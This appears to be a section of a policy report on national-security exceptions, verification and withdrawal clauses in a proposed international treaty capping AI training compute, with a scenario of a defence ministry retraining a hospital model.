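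American law on chemical inspections shows how a state can add an exception after a treaty is finished. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no right to refuse a challenge inspection and forbids reservations to its main articles. But in its 1998 implementing law, Congress allowed the president to refuse any inspection that he determined might threaten national security. A moratorium's parties should therefore read each other's domestic laws before the agreement takes effect, since an exception in a major member's law could seriously weaken the treaty.

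### What the AI drafts do

Neither Miotti's 2023 draft treaty, which also covers military systems, nor the later draft by Scher and colleagues has a security exception. Under the Scher draft, each state promises not to train above the cap and to stop its companies from doing so.

However, the draft makes several concessions that a defence ministry could use. Sensitive sites may get more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors, which the draft acknowledges other states might see as unfair. The American and Chinese vetoes over challenge inspections would also protect those countries' bases, and a carve-out could cover any defence work that the director considered safe.

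However, if the technical body cannot get enough assurance about a group of chips, the owner must switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Applied to an intelligence agency's data centre, this rule would be stricter than any security clause in existing treaties. Barnett expects that states may refuse access to military data centres and classified research. He points out that this causes problems even if they are hiding nothing, because their rivals cannot confirm it.

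Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have said publicly whether a training cap should bind its own armed forces. The closest they have come is the understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military decisions, which Bessent reported in November. It concerns how armies use models, so an army could train a model of any size and still comply.

### When the defence ministry wants the hospitals' model

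Suppose the hospitals have finished their model, and their government's defence ministry wants to use it to read wounded soldiers' scans. This needs no new training, but the ministry wants a copy of the weights at a closed base. The simplest answer is to refuse the copy and let army doctors send scans to the hospitals' cluster.

The ministry then decides to retrain the model to find vehicles in drone pictures. It has 256 H100s at the base, which can do about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP a day at 50% utilisation. Under the rules Scher and colleagues propose, this would be post-training, so the ministry would need the inspectors' approval above 10^22 FLOP and could not exceed 10^23. The chips would pass the first limit in 11 hours and the second in four and a half days, less than the five days an accused state has to explain itself. Satellites would probably not help, since Koopmanschap and Barten report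 that they reliably detect only sites about 40 times as large.

A model that finds tanks concerns arms control more than a moratorium on superintelligence. Other states would mainly want to know that the base was not training something else. If the ministry secretly ran a cluster as large as the hospitals' for a year, it could train a general model with about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 32 times the cap.

The hospitals probably could not refuse if their own government demanded the weights. The sponsoring state therefore has to promise in writing, before the exemption takes effect, not to take them. If it breaks that promise, the other parties should stop it from sponsoring further runs. Taking the model away from the hospitals would punish patients for something their doctors could not prevent.

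### Five remedies against a ministry that lies

Suppose a ministry plans to train a general model at a base and describes the base as a medical project. The simplest remedy is to allow no exceptions. Then the ministry has no legal excuse if somebody discovers the run, and nobody has to argue about its motives. But a ban doesn't by itself give inspectors access to the base, so it works only if the inspection rules are as strict as the training rule.

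Another option is a closed panel of cleared experts from rival states, who would read the secret justification and approve or refuse the run. A state with a real secret would be unlikely to show it to its main rival, so the panel would tend to see weaker or invented claims. A defence ministry could also show the panel an honest file about wounded soldiers while using the chips for something else. To rule that out, the experts would need to inspect the building and the chips, which is the access the ministry wants to avoid.

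A fixed and equal compute quota avoids disputes over whether a state's reasons justify an exemption. Unequal limits can lead a state to withdraw, as Japan eventually did from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed it fewer battleships than Britain or the United States. But a quota large enough to satisfy a major power would permit the training runs that other states fear, and inspectors could not measure the FLOP used inside a building closed to them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither on-chip metering of compute nor verification that protects secrets is yet good enough for governments to rely on.

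Limiting the number of chips would be easier. Thirty H100s at 50% utilisation would need almost 13 months to reach 10^24 FLOP, but they could still run a strong existing model for a small staff. They use roughly 30 kilowatts, which inspectors could check with a meter on a separate cable to the building. There is some precedent for checks from outside in a 1987 missile treaty, which let American and Soviet inspectors weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving certain former missile factories without entering the factories. However, chips are much easier to smuggle than missiles, and the ministry could hide a second site.

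Requiring states to give notice of an exemption, with reasons, would place little burden on an honest state. The 2014 research pause allowed exceptions for urgent national-security needs but did not require agencies to publish their reasons. A dishonest ministry could write "military medicine", but that would still give insiders a specific claim to contradict. Scher and colleagues propose cancelling secrecy agreements that prevent people from reporting violations, and having other states offer those people asylum.

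### Withdrawal as the only exit

Instead of granting an exception, the agreement could require a state that believes its survival is at stake to withdraw openly. The notice period would then give the other states time to respond.

| Text | Notice | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Extraordinary events must threaten the state's supreme interests |
| Finke | 4 months | Extraordinary events |
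| Miotti | 6 months | The state must describe the events |
| Scher and colleagues | 12 months | The state must also give up or disable its large AI clusters and chipmaking equipment |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | A state at war stays bound until the war ends |

The earlier version of MIRI's draft, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also requires 12 months' notice (Article XV).

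States have used these clauses for reasons of defence. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, arguing that it hindered protection against attacks by terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed it, and withdrew again in 2003. Many other members still do not recognise that withdrawal.

Twelve months' notice is too long in a real emergency, and a state that must surrender its chips gains little by leaving. An honest government might feel trapped, while a dishonest one would stay in the agreement and cheat. But if notice were shorter and states kept their chips, a state could collect monitored chips as a member, give four months' notice and then train whatever it liked.

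Finke recommends a withdrawal clause mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up, and would leave it out if no such country existed. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud computing could deter outsiders from trying to catch up and detect those that did. If that is right, the case for an easy exit is weaker, though the argument does not help a member that fears another member.

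Withdrawal is safer than an exception, because a state cannot withdraw quietly or claim afterward that it kept the rules. The hardest case is a state at war. Trade law gives such a state more freedom, while the nuclear ban treaty gives it less. The stricter rule suits a moratorium better, since enemies are most likely to attack a data centre during a war. But a government that thought it was losing would probably ignore that rule.
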